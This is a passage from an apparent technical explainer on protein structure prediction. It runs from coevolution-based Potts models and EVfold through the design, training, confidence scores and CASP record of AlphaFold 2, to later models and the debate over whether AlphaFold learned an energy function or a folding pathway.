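Direct coupling analysis applies the same idea to whole alignments, by fitting a single probability model to all the columns at once. Lapedes, Giraud and Jarzynski (2012), in *Using Sequence Alignments to Predict Protein Structure and Stability With High Accuracy*, a manuscript they had written ten years earlier, had already tried this type of model on 11 protein domains. Physicists call it a Potts model, after a model of magnets in which each atom can be in one of several states:

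P(A₁, …, A_L) = (1/Z) × exp [ Σ e_ij(A_i, A_j) + Σ h_i(A_i) ]

- P is the probability of a particular sequence in this protein family.
- L is the number of positions, and A_i is the residue (or gap) at position i.
- h_i(A) is the preference for residue A at position i, whatever the other positions hold. The second sum runs over all positions.
- e_ij(A, B) is the coupling, or the extra preference for having A at position i together with B at position j. The first sum counts each pair of positions once.
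- Z is the total of the exponential over every possible sequence, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The couplings and preferences are chosen so that the model reproduces the frequencies f_i and f_ij in the alignment. Of the many probability distributions that could match them, the Potts model has the highest entropy and therefore assumes the least beyond those frequencies. The negative of the expression in square brackets is an energy function, but it is derived from sequence counts and includes no physical forces.

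Fitting the model exactly is impractical. For a protein of 100 residues, Z has 21¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 10¹³², which is far more than the number of shapes in the textbook version of Levinthal's paradox. Weigt and colleagues used an approximation that took about four days to handle 60 positions. Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011), in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, found one that was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster:

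C_ij(A, B) = f_ij(A, B) − f_i(A) × f_j(B)

e_ij(A, B) ≈ −(C⁻¹)_ij(A, B)

C measures how much more often two residues occur together than they would by chance. C⁻¹ is its inverse, computed as in the three-position example, except that each position here has 20 rows and columns instead of one.

The approximation is crude. If the two types of residue in the example are coded as +1 and −1, the exact coupling between touching positions is 1.10, but the approximation gives 2.22. However, it correctly gives zero for positions 1 and 3, and contact prediction depends mostly on telling coupled pairs from uncoupled ones. Cocco and colleagues compared several ways of fitting the model and found that the choice made little difference to the predicted contacts.

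### From alignment to structure

Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011), in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, used these couplings to build complete structures. Their method, EVfold, works like this:

1. Take an alignment of the protein's family and count the frequencies, giving less weight to sequences that closely resemble others. Otherwise, recent common ancestry can look like coupling.
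2. Calculate the couplings by matrix inversion, then combine all those for each pair of positions into one score.
3. Rank the pairs by score and drop those that are close together along the chain. The top pairs form a predicted contact map, a grid that marks which positions touch.
4. Convert each predicted contact into a limit on the distance between two residues and add a prediction of where the helices and strands are. Starting from a stretched-out chain, compute shapes that fit these limits, as chemists do with data from nuclear magnetic resonance.
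5. Refine the shapes with a standard force field. Discard any with knots, and rank the rest by whether their helices and strands twist in the usual direction. This check is necessary because a structure and its mirror image have identical distances.

For a medium-sized protein, the whole procedure took well under an hour on a laptop. It used some physics, but only to refine shapes that the contacts had largely determined.

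Direct coupling analysis did well in early tests. Weigt and colleagues looked for contacts between two bacterial signalling proteins, using 2,546 matched pairs of sequences. Among the pairs of positions they could check against a crystal structure, the ten with the highest scores were all within 6 ångströms. In a ranking by mutual information, the first pair was correct but the second was wrong. Morcos and colleagues then tested 131 families of protein domains against 856 known structures. On average, 84% of each family's top 20 pairs were contacts by the common 8-ångström limit. For each family they used the known structure that best matched the predictions, which favours the method a little. They could go a median of 52 pairs down the list with at least 70% still correct, compared with 5 for mutual information.

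Marks and colleagues predicted structures for 15 proteins of 48 to 258 residues. They did not use templates or fragments of known structures. These are some of the top-ranked models:

| Protein | Residues | Sequences in family | Error in ångströms (residues counted) | TM-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ras, a signalling protein | 161 | 10,000 | 3.5 (161) | 0.70 |
| Trypsin, a digestive enzyme | 223 | 16,000 | 4.3 (186) | 0.60 |
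| ELAV4, an RNA-binding protein | 71 | 28,000 | 2.9 (67) | 0.57 |
| Rhodopsin, a light sensor | 258 | 27,000 | 4.8 (171) | 0.50 |
| SPTB2, part of the cell's skeleton | 108 | 4,000 | 4.0 (47) | 0.37 |
| PCBP1, an RNA-binding protein | 63 | 9,000 | 4.7 (46) | 0.25 |

The paper's headline error of 2.7–4.8 ångströms is a little low because it excludes the residues that fit worst, including more than half of the residues in SPTB2. By TM-score, seven of the 15 models were above the usual threshold of 0.5, and rhodopsin was at the threshold. The structures of all 15 proteins were already known, although the ranking did not use them. Even so, this was a large advance. Marks and colleagues write that earlier methods without templates had succeeded only on proteins of fewer than 80 residues, and their model of Ras, which is twice that length, was good along its whole length.

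Good structures were possible even when 30–50% of the predicted contacts were wrong, and 0.5 to 0.75 contacts per residue were usually enough.

### How many sequences the method needs

The usual rule of thumb is that predicting contacts takes at least 1,000 sequences that are not near-copies of one another. A model for a protein of 100 residues has about two million independent parameters, and a small alignment leaves most of them poorly determined. The number needed varies between families. When Morcos and colleagues thinned out the alignments of two families, about 250 distinct sequences were still enough to get the top pairs right. Marks and colleagues repeated their predictions with older releases of Pfam, a database of protein families. The roughly 600 sequences available in 1999 were enough to predict the structure of the bacterial protein CheY to within 3.3 ångströms, but the enzyme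 RNase H needed 5,000 or more to get within 4.

Longer proteins generally need more sequences because they have more pairs of positions to tell apart. *Large-scale determination of previously unsolved protein structures using evolutionary information* therefore estimates the reliability of a predicted contact partly from the number of sequences divided by the protein's length. The sequences also need to vary, because a position that never changes cannot correlate with any other.

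These requirements ruled out most proteins at first. According to Cocco and colleagues, about 600 families in Pfam had more than 1,000 sequences in 2006, and 6,783 out of 16,230 did by 2015. *Co-evolution techniques are reshaping the way we do structural bioinformatics* cites a lower estimate, that about a quarter of families had enough sequences for reliable predictions. Researchers found more relatives in metagenomes, which are collections of DNA taken directly from environments such as soil, seawater and the gut. One group used over two billion metagenomic protein sequences to predict structures for 614 more families. But *How much metagenome data is needed for protein structure prediction* describes a later study that used only 97 million sequences, all from the ocean, and predicted 27 structures that the larger collection had not yielded.

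### What the model explains

Each number in a Potts model has a defined meaning, so if the model predicts a contact, a researcher can look up the couplings behind it and see which combinations of residues the family favours. There is also experimental evidence that these combinations matter. Cocco and colleagues describe how Ranganathan's group made artificial sequences of the 35-residue WW domain by shuffling each column of an alignment separately, which preserved the residue frequencies at each position but destroyed the pair patterns. None of the 43 sequences they tested folded correctly. When they shuffled the columns while roughly preserving the pair frequencies, about 30% folded, compared with 67% of the natural sequences.

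The model's energies also provide some information about stability. Lapedes and colleagues compared them with the measured melting temperatures of the protein Fyn SH3 and 11 of its mutants. The correlation was 0.91 with the couplings included and close to zero without them. The difference is striking, but it comes from 12 data points, and the mutations were at three positions that they had picked for their strong covariation.

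Biologists disagree about whether residues covary because natural selection favours changes that compensate for earlier ones. Talavera, Lovell and Whelan (2015), in *Covariation Is a Poor Measure of Molecular Coevolution*, found that most covarying changes lie on different branches of the evolutionary tree, so a change and its supposed compensation may be independent events. They also found that the pairs with the strongest signal tend to evolve slowly. Residues in a protein's core change slowly and have many neighbours, which could explain why covarying residues are often in contact. *The Structural Determinants of Intra-Protein Compensatory Substitutions* compared coevolving residues with random sites that had similar rates of change or similar exposure to water, and found that the coevolving residues were still more likely to be in contact. Slow evolution is therefore unlikely to explain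 the whole signal, but this doesn't show that one change usually prompts the other. The Potts model works in either case, because it contains no evolutionary tree and no order of events.

Some of the apparent mistakes fit the selection explanation well, because selection acts on whatever keeps a protein working, including more than the contacts within a single copy. In the bacterial protein NtrC1, three of the top 20 pairs were more than 10 ångströms apart within a single copy. NtrC1 works as a ring of seven copies, and Morcos and colleagues found that all three pairs were within 5 ångströms across the boundary between neighbouring copies. They traced other distant pairs to a shared metal ion or to a second shape that the protein can adopt.

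The model includes no comparable account of folding. Nothing in its formula represents time, temperature or a half-folded chain. EVfold begins with a stretched-out chain, but then applies limits that a real chain does not have, taken from the finished structures of the whole family. Marks and colleagues found it interesting that so few couplings determine the structure, because a few interactions might also determine the folding pathway, but they added that their method does not depend on whether they do.

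Researchers thus understood AlphaFold's main source of information before AlphaFold existed. In the 2026 essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the structure-prediction researcher couteiral argues that AlphaFold 2's fundamental breakthrough was its ability to extract this information. According to the essay, John Jumper had worked with coevolutionary contact predictions during his PhD, before he joined DeepMind. AlphaFold 3 still depends on a protein's relatives. *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* shows this with a protein that evolved only in a computer simulation and has no natural relatives. AlphaFold 3's confidence score for the predicted structure was 41.6 out of 100 when it was given the sequence alone, and 95.9 when the researchers added an alignment of the protein's simulated relatives.

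## How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure, and how well

EVfold predicted contacts first and then used separate software to build a chain that fitted them. The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in CASP13 in 2018, also worked in two stages. A neural network predicted the distances between residues, and a minimisation program then looked for a structure that matched them. AlphaFold 2 combines the stages in a single network that takes an alignment as input and outputs atomic coordinates. Lupas and colleagues explain that training could therefore adjust every part of the network to improve the final structure, rather than an intermediate result such as a contact map.

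### From one sequence to two tables

HP35, the 35-residue villin fragment, is a convenient protein to follow through the network, although a correct prediction would prove little because its structure was in the Protein Data Bank long before AlphaFold 2's training began. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. The program first searches several databases for sequences related to the target and aligns them in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). One of these databases covers 2.2 billion protein sequences, including metagenomic ones. The program also looks for templates, which are solved structures of related proteins, and adds the coordinates of a few to the input if it finds any. Both searches use loose criteria and let in some false matches, but the network was trained on input with similar errors.

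The network keeps its working data in two tables. The MSA table holds the alignment, and the pair table has a cell for every pair of residues. If the search for HP35 yields 500 sequences, the sizes are

MSA table: 500 × 35 = 17,500 cells

pair table: 35 × 35 = 1,225 cells

Each cell in the pair table holds a list of numbers. *How the technologies behind self-driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL-E2 are changing structural biology*, a 2024 review, describes the table as a generalised contact map. The lists can hold any information about a pair of residues that proves useful in training, not just whether the two touch.

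### The Evoformer and its triangles

The two tables pass through 48 blocks of the same design, which Jumper and colleagues call Evoformer blocks, and each block updates both tables. Much of the updating uses attention, an operation that became popular in language models. To update a cell, attention scores how relevant every other cell in the same row or column is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in the weighted average of those cells' contents. When attention runs along a row of the MSA table, the pair table adjusts the scores, so more information can pass between residues that seem to be related in space.

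Information also flows from the MSA table to the pair table:

change to pair(i, j) = Σ m(s, i) ⊗ m(s, j)

Here m(s, i) is a list of numbers that the network computes from the cell for sequence s and residue i. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and the sum runs over all the sequences. If each list recorded only which of the 21 symbols stands at that position, the sum would count how many sequences have residue A at position i and residue B at position j. Direct coupling analysis starts from these counts. AlphaFold can extract more than these counts because it learns during training what to put in the lists. Earlier networks did this step once, but AlphaFold repeats it in every block, after updating the MSA table.

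The pair table needs a further kind of update because its cells are not independent. HP35 has 35 × 34 / 2 = 595 distances between residues, but 3 × 35 − 6 = 99 numbers are enough to fix the relative positions of 35 points in space. Most sets of 595 distances therefore describe no possible shape. The simplest restriction is the triangle inequality. Take the three phenylalanines in HP35's core, at positions 6, 10 and 17, and suppose that the first two are 6 ångströms apart and the last two 8. Then

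distance(6, 17) ≤ 6 + 8 = 14 ångströms

Jumper and colleagues built the updates around such triangles. One of them has the form

change to pair(i, j) = Σ a(i, k) × b(j, k)

where a and b are again numbers that the network computes from the pair table, and the sum runs over every third residue k. So what the table holds about 6–10 and 17–10 feeds into the cell for 6–17. A second triangle update uses attention: when the cell for i–j draws on the cell for i–k, the weight also depends on the cell for j–k, which is the missing side. Neither formula forces the distances to be consistent. They only bring together the numbers that have to agree, and training does the rest.

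### From tables to atoms

After the last block, the structure module converts the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue's backbone as a rigid triangle of three atoms, with a position and an orientation. At the start, all 35 triangles of HP35 have the same position and orientation. The module then moves and rotates them in several rounds, using the pair table and the MSA table's top row, which represents the target.

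These rounds use a form of attention that depends on the residues' positions in space. The network computes the positions of a few points attached to each residue's triangle, and two residues affect each other more when their points are close together. Because only the distances between points matter, rotating the whole protein does not change the result, so the network doesn't have to learn from examples that a rotated protein is the same protein.

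The module does not keep the chain joined. Neighbouring triangles can drift apart, and Jumper and colleagues call the collection a "residue gas". Free triangles can all improve their positions at once, whereas moving one loop of a joined chain would move everything attached to it. Small additional networks predict the angles of the side chains, which determine the positions of the remaining heavy atoms. A standard force field, Amber, pulls the bonds into their proper geometry only at the end. This step, the only conventional molecular physics in the procedure, removes unrealistic bonds and clashes but does not improve accuracy as measured by GDT_TS.

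The network then feeds its output back in as extra input and runs again, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. Their analysis used four passes, or 4 × 48 = 192 Evoformer blocks. A protein of 384 residues takes about a minute on one graphics processor, not counting the database search. Five separately trained versions of the network each make a prediction, and the program keeps the one with the highest confidence.

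### The confidence scores

AlphaFold estimates the accuracy of its prediction at each residue. This estimate, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and predicts the residue's score on the local distance difference test (lDDT). For each residue, the test takes the distances to all neighbours within 15 ångströms in the experimental structure. It finds the percentage of these distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, then averages the four percentages. The test does not require overlaying the two structures, so a misplaced domain does not spoil the scores of residues elsewhere. A second estimate, pTM, predicts the TM-score of the whole chain. The network calculates it from the predicted error in the relative position of each pair of residues.

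Jumper and colleagues compared both estimates with the true scores of 10,795 protein chains that were newer than any in the training data. The best-fitting lines were

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

TM-score = 0.98 × pTM + 0.07

A chain with an average pLDDT of 80 should therefore have a true score of about 79. pLDDT is very well calibrated on average, but individual chains scatter around the line. Its correlation with the true score is 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation between chains.

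Other programs that rate models were much worse at recognising how accurate AlphaFold's models were. In 2020 the CASP community modelled ten proteins of the virus that causes Covid-19. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that experimenters later solved the structures of two, and that AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate. Only one of the rating programs had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one protein. Several of these programs rated models by how well they agreed with other groups' models, which works badly when only one group is right.

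A high pLDDT means that the network expects a small error. It is not a measurement of how stable the protein is.

### Training

AlphaFold 2 was trained on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by the end of April 2018. It saw random stretches of 256 residues at first and 384 later. Each protein from a large family was sampled less often, so that well-studied proteins would not dominate. The main stage of training covered about 10 million samples and took a week, and fine-tuning took another four days.

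At each step a loss function measures how wrong the output is. Its main term, the frame-aligned point error, looks at the structure from the position of each residue in turn:

error = average over all k and i of min( |p(i, k) − t(i, k)|, limit )

Here p(i, k) is the predicted position of atom i as seen from residue k, and t(i, k) is its true position from the same viewpoint. The limit keeps a few badly placed atoms from dominating the average. Comparing positions from each residue's viewpoint also gives a mirror-image structure a large error, because an atom that should lie above a residue's triangle lies below it. EVfold needed a separate check for mirror images.

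Other terms train the network to predict distances from the pair table, place side chains correctly and estimate its own accuracy. The network also has to restore residues that have been hidden or changed in the alignment during training. Jumper and colleagues included this task so that the network would learn how positions vary together without being given a formula for covariation, such as mutual information.

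The databank is small for machine learning, and Jumper and colleagues added AlphaFold's own predictions to the training set. They trained a first network, used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences with no known structure, and kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the databank. They gave the new network only part of each alignment, so it had to predict the same structure from less evidence. This technique, called self-distillation, improved accuracy considerably, although the network was already very accurate when trained on the databank alone.

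### What was built in and what was learned

AlphaFold 2 is often described as a pure pattern-learner, but its designers put in a good deal of knowledge by hand.

| Knowledge | How AlphaFold 2 gets it |
|---|---|
| Related proteins have similar structures | Supplied with each target, as an alignment and templates |
| A rotated protein is the same protein | Built into the structure module exactly |
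| Shape of the backbone within one residue | Built in, as a rigid triangle |
| Distances must fit together in space | Encouraged by the triangle updates, but learned |
| Neighbouring residues are joined | Encouraged late in training, then enforced by the force field |
| Proteins have a handedness | Learned, mainly from the frame-aligned error |
| Which correlated changes indicate contact | Learned |
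| How hydrogen bonds form and side chains pack | Learned |

The facts built into AlphaFold 2 are general ones about geometry, chemistry and evolution. They hold for every protein, so they don't explain why one sequence forms helices and another forms sheets. Everything that distinguishes one fold from another comes from the alignment, the templates or the trained weights. Jumper and colleagues point out that AlphaFold forms hydrogen bonds correctly without any score for them, whereas Rosetta's designers wrote one explicitly.

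In CASP14 the network also accurately placed the side chains around zinc ions and haem groups, though its input had no information about either and its output included neither. Jumper and colleagues attribute this to the training target, which is the structure most likely to appear in the databank. If proteins with a certain sequence pattern usually hold a zinc ion, the most likely structure has a gap of the right shape for one. This is useful to biologists, but the network predicts the structures crystallographers tend to find, which are not quite the same as those a bare chain would form in water.

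Jumper and colleagues retrained the network with various components removed and found that many different mechanisms contribute to its accuracy. Recycling helps markedly. Either triangle update works without the other, but having both is better. The accuracy therefore does not come from a single idea that could serve as a theory of folding.

The alignment mattered more. When Jumper and colleagues reran the CASP14 proteins without one large metagenomic database, the average GDT_TS fell by 0.4 points, and without another it fell by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1. Even then, the scores for most proteins hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Across a larger set of newer structures, accuracy dropped substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences (counting near-copies as one), and having more than 100 added little. Potts models needed about 1,000. Jumper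 and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape but relies on it much less to refine that shape.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues found no such drop among the hardest targets in CASP14, and noted that AlphaFold sometimes predicts a structure accurately from a single sequence. But the CASP set is much smaller, so Jumper's result is the better guide to average performance. Alignments also don't help much when a protein gets its shape from its partners. AlphaFold 2 was much weaker on chains that have more contacts with other kinds of chain than with themselves, such as the bridging parts of large complexes.

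### The CASP record

Predictions for CASP's hardest targets, those with no detectable resemblance to a solved structure, improved in two jumps. The figures below are from CASP's summary.

| Round | GDT_TS of the best models, hardest targets | Precision of the best contact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | 52.9 on average | 47% |
| CASP13 (2018) | 65.7 on average | 70% |
| CASP14 (2020) | about 85 (end of the trend line) | no noticeable change |

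Deep learning produced the first jump, when several groups began to use image-recognition networks to predict contacts and distances. The first AlphaFold led that round, but it had the best model for only about a third of the targets. AlphaFold 2 accounted for almost all of the second jump. Contact predictions had stopped improving by then, perhaps because most groups had turned to predicting distances, so better contact predictions cannot explain the second jump.

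AlphaFold 2's median backbone error in CASP14 was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best group, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in both cases. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. In CASP's official ranking, AlphaFold 2 scored on average 2.65 standard deviations above the mean for each target, and the runner-up, David Baker's group, scored 0.99 above. Another group had a higher GDT_TS than AlphaFold 2 on only four targets.

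Two pieces of evidence suggest that the result was not peculiar to CASP. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, CASP targets are harder on average than a randomly chosen new structure. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 newer chains from the databank that had no close template in the training data, and the median error was 1.46 ångströms. This is slightly higher than the CASP figure, which is unsurprising because they measured whole chains, where a small mistake in how two domains fit together adds to the error everywhere.

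The assessors were suspicious at first. Lupas and colleagues recount an online meeting in August 2020 at which one assessor said that the anonymous group 427 had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data for a receptor from a heat-loving microbe but had failed for almost a decade to determine its structure. Crystallographers can often solve a structure from such data if they start with a good enough approximate model. With group 427's model, the laboratory solved it readily. The next best groups' models had the right overall fold but too many local errors. This is unusually strong evidence that the prediction was genuine, because nobody had a structure to copy.

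About two thirds of CASP14's targets reached a GDT_TS above 90, which the organisers regard as comparable with experiment. Above that level, it is difficult to tell whether the model or the experiment is wrong when they disagree. For seven targets, one assessor examined 105 residues where the best models disagreed with the crystal structure. Of these, 64 lay near a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which may have pushed them out of their natural position. For a structure determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, the best models fitted the raw data better than the published structure did. Other mismatches arose because the competitors lacked information. One poor score was for a piece of a bacterial flagellum that is held by its neighbours in a shape it would not take alone, and the competitors had not received details of those neighbours.

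The CASP organisers added a refinement category in 2008 because they expected statistical methods to reach a limit, and thought only simulating the forces between atoms could bring models to atomic accuracy. In CASP14, only four refinement methods improved their starting models on average, and none of the refined models came close to the accuracy of AlphaFold 2's unrefined ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that this expectation was probably incorrect.

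Lupas and colleagues describe the problem of computing atomic structures from sequence as "solved, at least for single, ordered, proteins", provided the program has access to the sequence and structure databases. They dismiss as semantics the objection that a solution should also bring understanding. The objection seems more serious if the aim is a theory of folding, but they are right that CASP never required one.

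### From AlphaFold 3 to CASP17

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts proteins together with the DNA, RNA and small molecules that bind to them. It replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step. Also in 2024, Jumper and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. The other half went to Baker for designing new proteins.

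Other predictors try to replace the alignment with a protein language model, which trains on a vast number of sequences by filling in hidden residues, much as AlphaFold 2 does in a side task. ESMFold adds a structure module to such a model and needs only the target sequence, because the language model has already learned evolutionary patterns. Its successor, ESMFold2, appeared in May 2026. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that its developers at Biohub, a research institute in San Francisco, used it to predict 1.1 billion structures, compared with a little over 200 million in the AlphaFold database. Biohub says it outperforms AlphaFold 3, including on antibodies bound to their targets. Martin Steinegger, who worked on AlphaFold 2's sequence databases, wants to know how well it handles proteins unlike any already known, since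 the first ESMFold was not especially good at them. This matters because a model that has learned from known families may be of little use outside them.

General-purpose AI agents also depend on the databases. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to predict structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without it.

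At CASP, attention moved from single proteins to complexes. In CASP15, in 2022, methods built on AlphaFold 2 nearly doubled the accuracy of the contacts between chains in the best models. CASP (2026) describes a "performance plateau" in the next round, CASP16, in 2024, and lists where deep learning still falls short. Antibodies bound to their targets were a major area of failure. Predictions for small molecules often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially where no similar complex was known, and for RNA and DNA the networks were usually no better than older methods. Among ordinary proteins, the organisers listed three weak spots: proteins with shallow alignments, membrane proteins and very large proteins.

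They designed CASP17 around these weaknesses and held its conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single-protein structures and immune complexes, according to Mao and Yang's (2026) Xinhua report, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, which relies on the supercomputer centre's own account. The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines side by side and selects the best of their candidate structures. On that description, its advantage came from combining and choosing between predictors, not from a new explanation of how proteins fold.

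In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, published in August 2026, Randolph confirms a newspaper report that the company had dissolved the group. Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for the AI company Anthropic. Others had gone to different Google projects or to Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery offshoot, many of them more than a year earlier. The database and the prediction server stayed online. CASP's John Moult, who had said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, was not surprised by the breakup. He thought DeepMind had picked a problem on which success would be easy to verify, and had succeeded. But researchers still struggle to predict the shapes many proteins take as they work, or how other molecules will bind to them. Moult told Randolph that a "whole string of these problems" was not yet fully solved.

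## Whether AlphaFold learned an energy function or a folding pathway

AlphaFold 2's designers did not give it an energy function for choosing between shapes or train it on examples of proteins folding. It could still have learned an energy function or a folding pathway as a by-product of learning to predict final structures. Two studies seem to disagree about whether it did. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) found that AlphaFold can rank candidate structures more accurately than programs built for the purpose, and took this as evidence of a learned energy function. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) found that the shapes AlphaFold and similar programs produce on the way to a prediction are largely unrelated to how real proteins fold.

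Both can be right, because predicting how a protein folds involves several abilities:

- Scoring: given a sequence and a shape, judge how well they match.
- Search: given only a sequence, find the shape that scores best.
- Pathway: describe, in order, the shapes a real chain passes through as it folds.

In a physical simulation like those run on the Anton supercomputer, the force field scores each shape, the motion of the atoms carries out the search, and a recording of that motion is a predicted pathway. Rosetta also scores and searches, but it moves from shape to shape by swapping in fragments of other proteins, which no real chain does, so its steps don't predict a pathway. A program can also be good at scoring without being able to search well or describe a pathway.

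### Ranking candidate structures without an alignment

Roney and Ovchinnikov wanted to explain why AlphaFold needs an alignment when a real protein folds without one. They proposed that the network has learned a function that scores how well any shape suits a sequence, but that there are too many shapes to search. In their view, the alignment leads the network to roughly the right region, and its later layers then improve the structure step by step toward the best-scoring shape nearby. AlphaFold's confidence scores might come from the same function.

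To test whether the network can score shapes without evolutionary data, they removed the alignment and used the template input to supply "decoys", which are candidate structures of varying quality for the target protein. If the network can do this, it should assign high confidence to good decoys and low confidence to bad ones.

A template normally contains more than a backbone shape, so they removed anything else that might reveal the answer. They replaced the template's sequence with gap symbols, because AlphaFold was overconfident about any decoy whose sequence closely matched the target's. Side chains would also have revealed the sequence, so they hid all of each side chain except its first carbon atom, which AlphaFold uses to measure distances between residues. Glycine lacks this carbon, so they added one to each glycine.

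They then combined three numbers:

composite score = pLDDT × pTM × TM-score between the decoy and AlphaFold's output

The last factor is necessary because AlphaFold's confidence applies to its own output, which can differ from the decoy. Suppose AlphaFold turns a poor decoy into a good structure with a pLDDT of 0.90 (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and a pTM of 0.85. If the output has a TM-score of only 0.40 to the decoy, the composite score is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.40 ≈ 0.31. A good decoy that comes out almost unchanged, with the same pLDDT and pTM but a TM-score of 0.95, would get 0.73.

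The main test used 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. Roney and Ovchinnikov compared AlphaFold with Rosetta's energy function and with DeepAccNet, a neural network trained to estimate the accuracy of protein models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked all the decoys correctly.

| Method | Average rank correlation with true quality | Average TM-score of the top-ranked decoy |
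|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold composite score | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta energy | 0.760 | 0.901 |

When AlphaFold predicted these proteins from sequence alone, with neither an alignment nor a template, its predictions had an average TM-score of 0.408, which usually means the wrong fold. For most of these proteins, then, the composite score could be used to identify a good structure that AlphaFold could not have predicted from sequence alone, so it was not simply ranking decoys by how closely they resembled AlphaFold's own prediction.

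Many of the 133 native structures may also have been in AlphaFold's training data. A second test largely avoids this problem because its targets were newer than that data. Roney and Ovchinnikov used their composite score to repeat a CASP14 contest for programs that rate models, which covered the 150 best models from automatic servers for each target. They measured how much accuracy a user would lose by using each program's top-ranked model instead of the best one available. The loss was significantly smaller with AlphaFold than with any program that had entered.

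These results are strong evidence that AlphaFold can score structures without evolutionary data for the target, but weaker evidence about how it does so. Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, describe an alternative view in which AlphaFold recognises a type of fold from evolutionary data and then makes fairly small geometric corrections. They point out that the two views are compatible. A network that had learned what real protein structures look like, and which sequences go with them, would also rank decoys well.

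### What "energy" means here

Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" for any function that has its best value near the native structure and generally tracks how likely a sequence is to adopt a given shape. They say explicitly that they don't mean a literal thermodynamic free energy. In *Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics* (2022), a commentary published with the paper, Nourmohammad, Pun and Visani make the stronger claim that AlphaFold predicts structures in a way that reflects the physical interactions between amino acids. They hope researchers can extract those interactions from the model.

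The experiment does not establish that much. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so a function that gave three decoys energies of 1, 2 and 3 would do as well as one that gave them 1, 10 and 1,000. Stability depends on the size of the differences and on how the folded protein compares with the huge variety of unfolded chains. Ranking decoys only compares candidate structures with each other.

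Some evidence also suggests that confidence scores leave out useful physics and so can't completely substitute for an energy. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,766 proteins designed to bind a target and tested in the laboratory. Physics-based scores helped separate the true binders from the rest, even when structure predictors' confidence scores were already available. The analysis concerns binding between proteins, so it doesn't directly contradict results on single chains.

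### Searching without an alignment

If AlphaFold has a good scoring function, searching for the shape with the best score should predict a protein's structure without an alignment. Roney and Ovchinnikov tried this by linking two copies of the network. The first took an arbitrary sequence and produced a shape. The second scored that shape as a candidate structure for the target protein. They then repeatedly adjusted the first copy's sequence to raise the score. Compared with an ordinary run on the target's sequence alone, this improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins.

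Sometimes the procedure got stuck on a wrong structure and its confidence was low. The score correctly indicated that the structure was poor, but the search had failed to find a better one.

The same difference appeared when they reversed the problem and looked for a sequence to fit a given backbone. With the backbone supplied as a template, the designed sequences matched the natural ones at 29.1% of positions, comparable to Rosetta. Without the template, the figure was significantly lower. They attribute this to AlphaFold often failing to find the correct structure on its own and so rejecting sequences that would have folded correctly.

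Chang and Perez (2024), in *AlphaFold2 knows some protein folding principles*, tested search on a much larger scale, using 7,418 proteins of 30 to 250 residues. They gave AlphaFold each protein's sequence alone, with no alignment or template, and fed the predicted structure back in as structural input for the next round, for up to 500 rounds. They counted a run as successful if it came within 3 ångströms of the native structure. The success rate was about 20% for chains shorter than 50 residues and under 5% for those longer than 100. Chang and Perez acknowledge that Rosetta and some physics-based programs have done better without alignments on proteins of similar length.

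AlphaFold predicted the structures of computer-designed sequences much more easily. Chang and Perez used ProteinMPNN, a network that designs sequences for a given backbone, to make 20 new sequences for each of six small proteins. For most of these, AlphaFold found the intended structure within a few rounds. They think this is because designed sequences have more favourable interactions between residues that are close together along the chain. Natural proteins rely more on contacts between distant parts of the chain, and an alignment is especially informative about those contacts.

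### Comparing intermediate shapes with folding experiments

Outeiral and colleagues examined the pathway directly, using 170 proteins with existing experimental data on their folding. Ninety were two-state folders, which go from unfolded to folded in one concerted step, and 80 were multistate folders, which pause at one or more intermediate shapes. They modified seven structure-prediction programs to save the series of shapes, or trajectory, that each produced on the way to its prediction. Five of the programs generated 200 trajectories per protein, and the two slowest, Rosetta and a similar program, generated 10.

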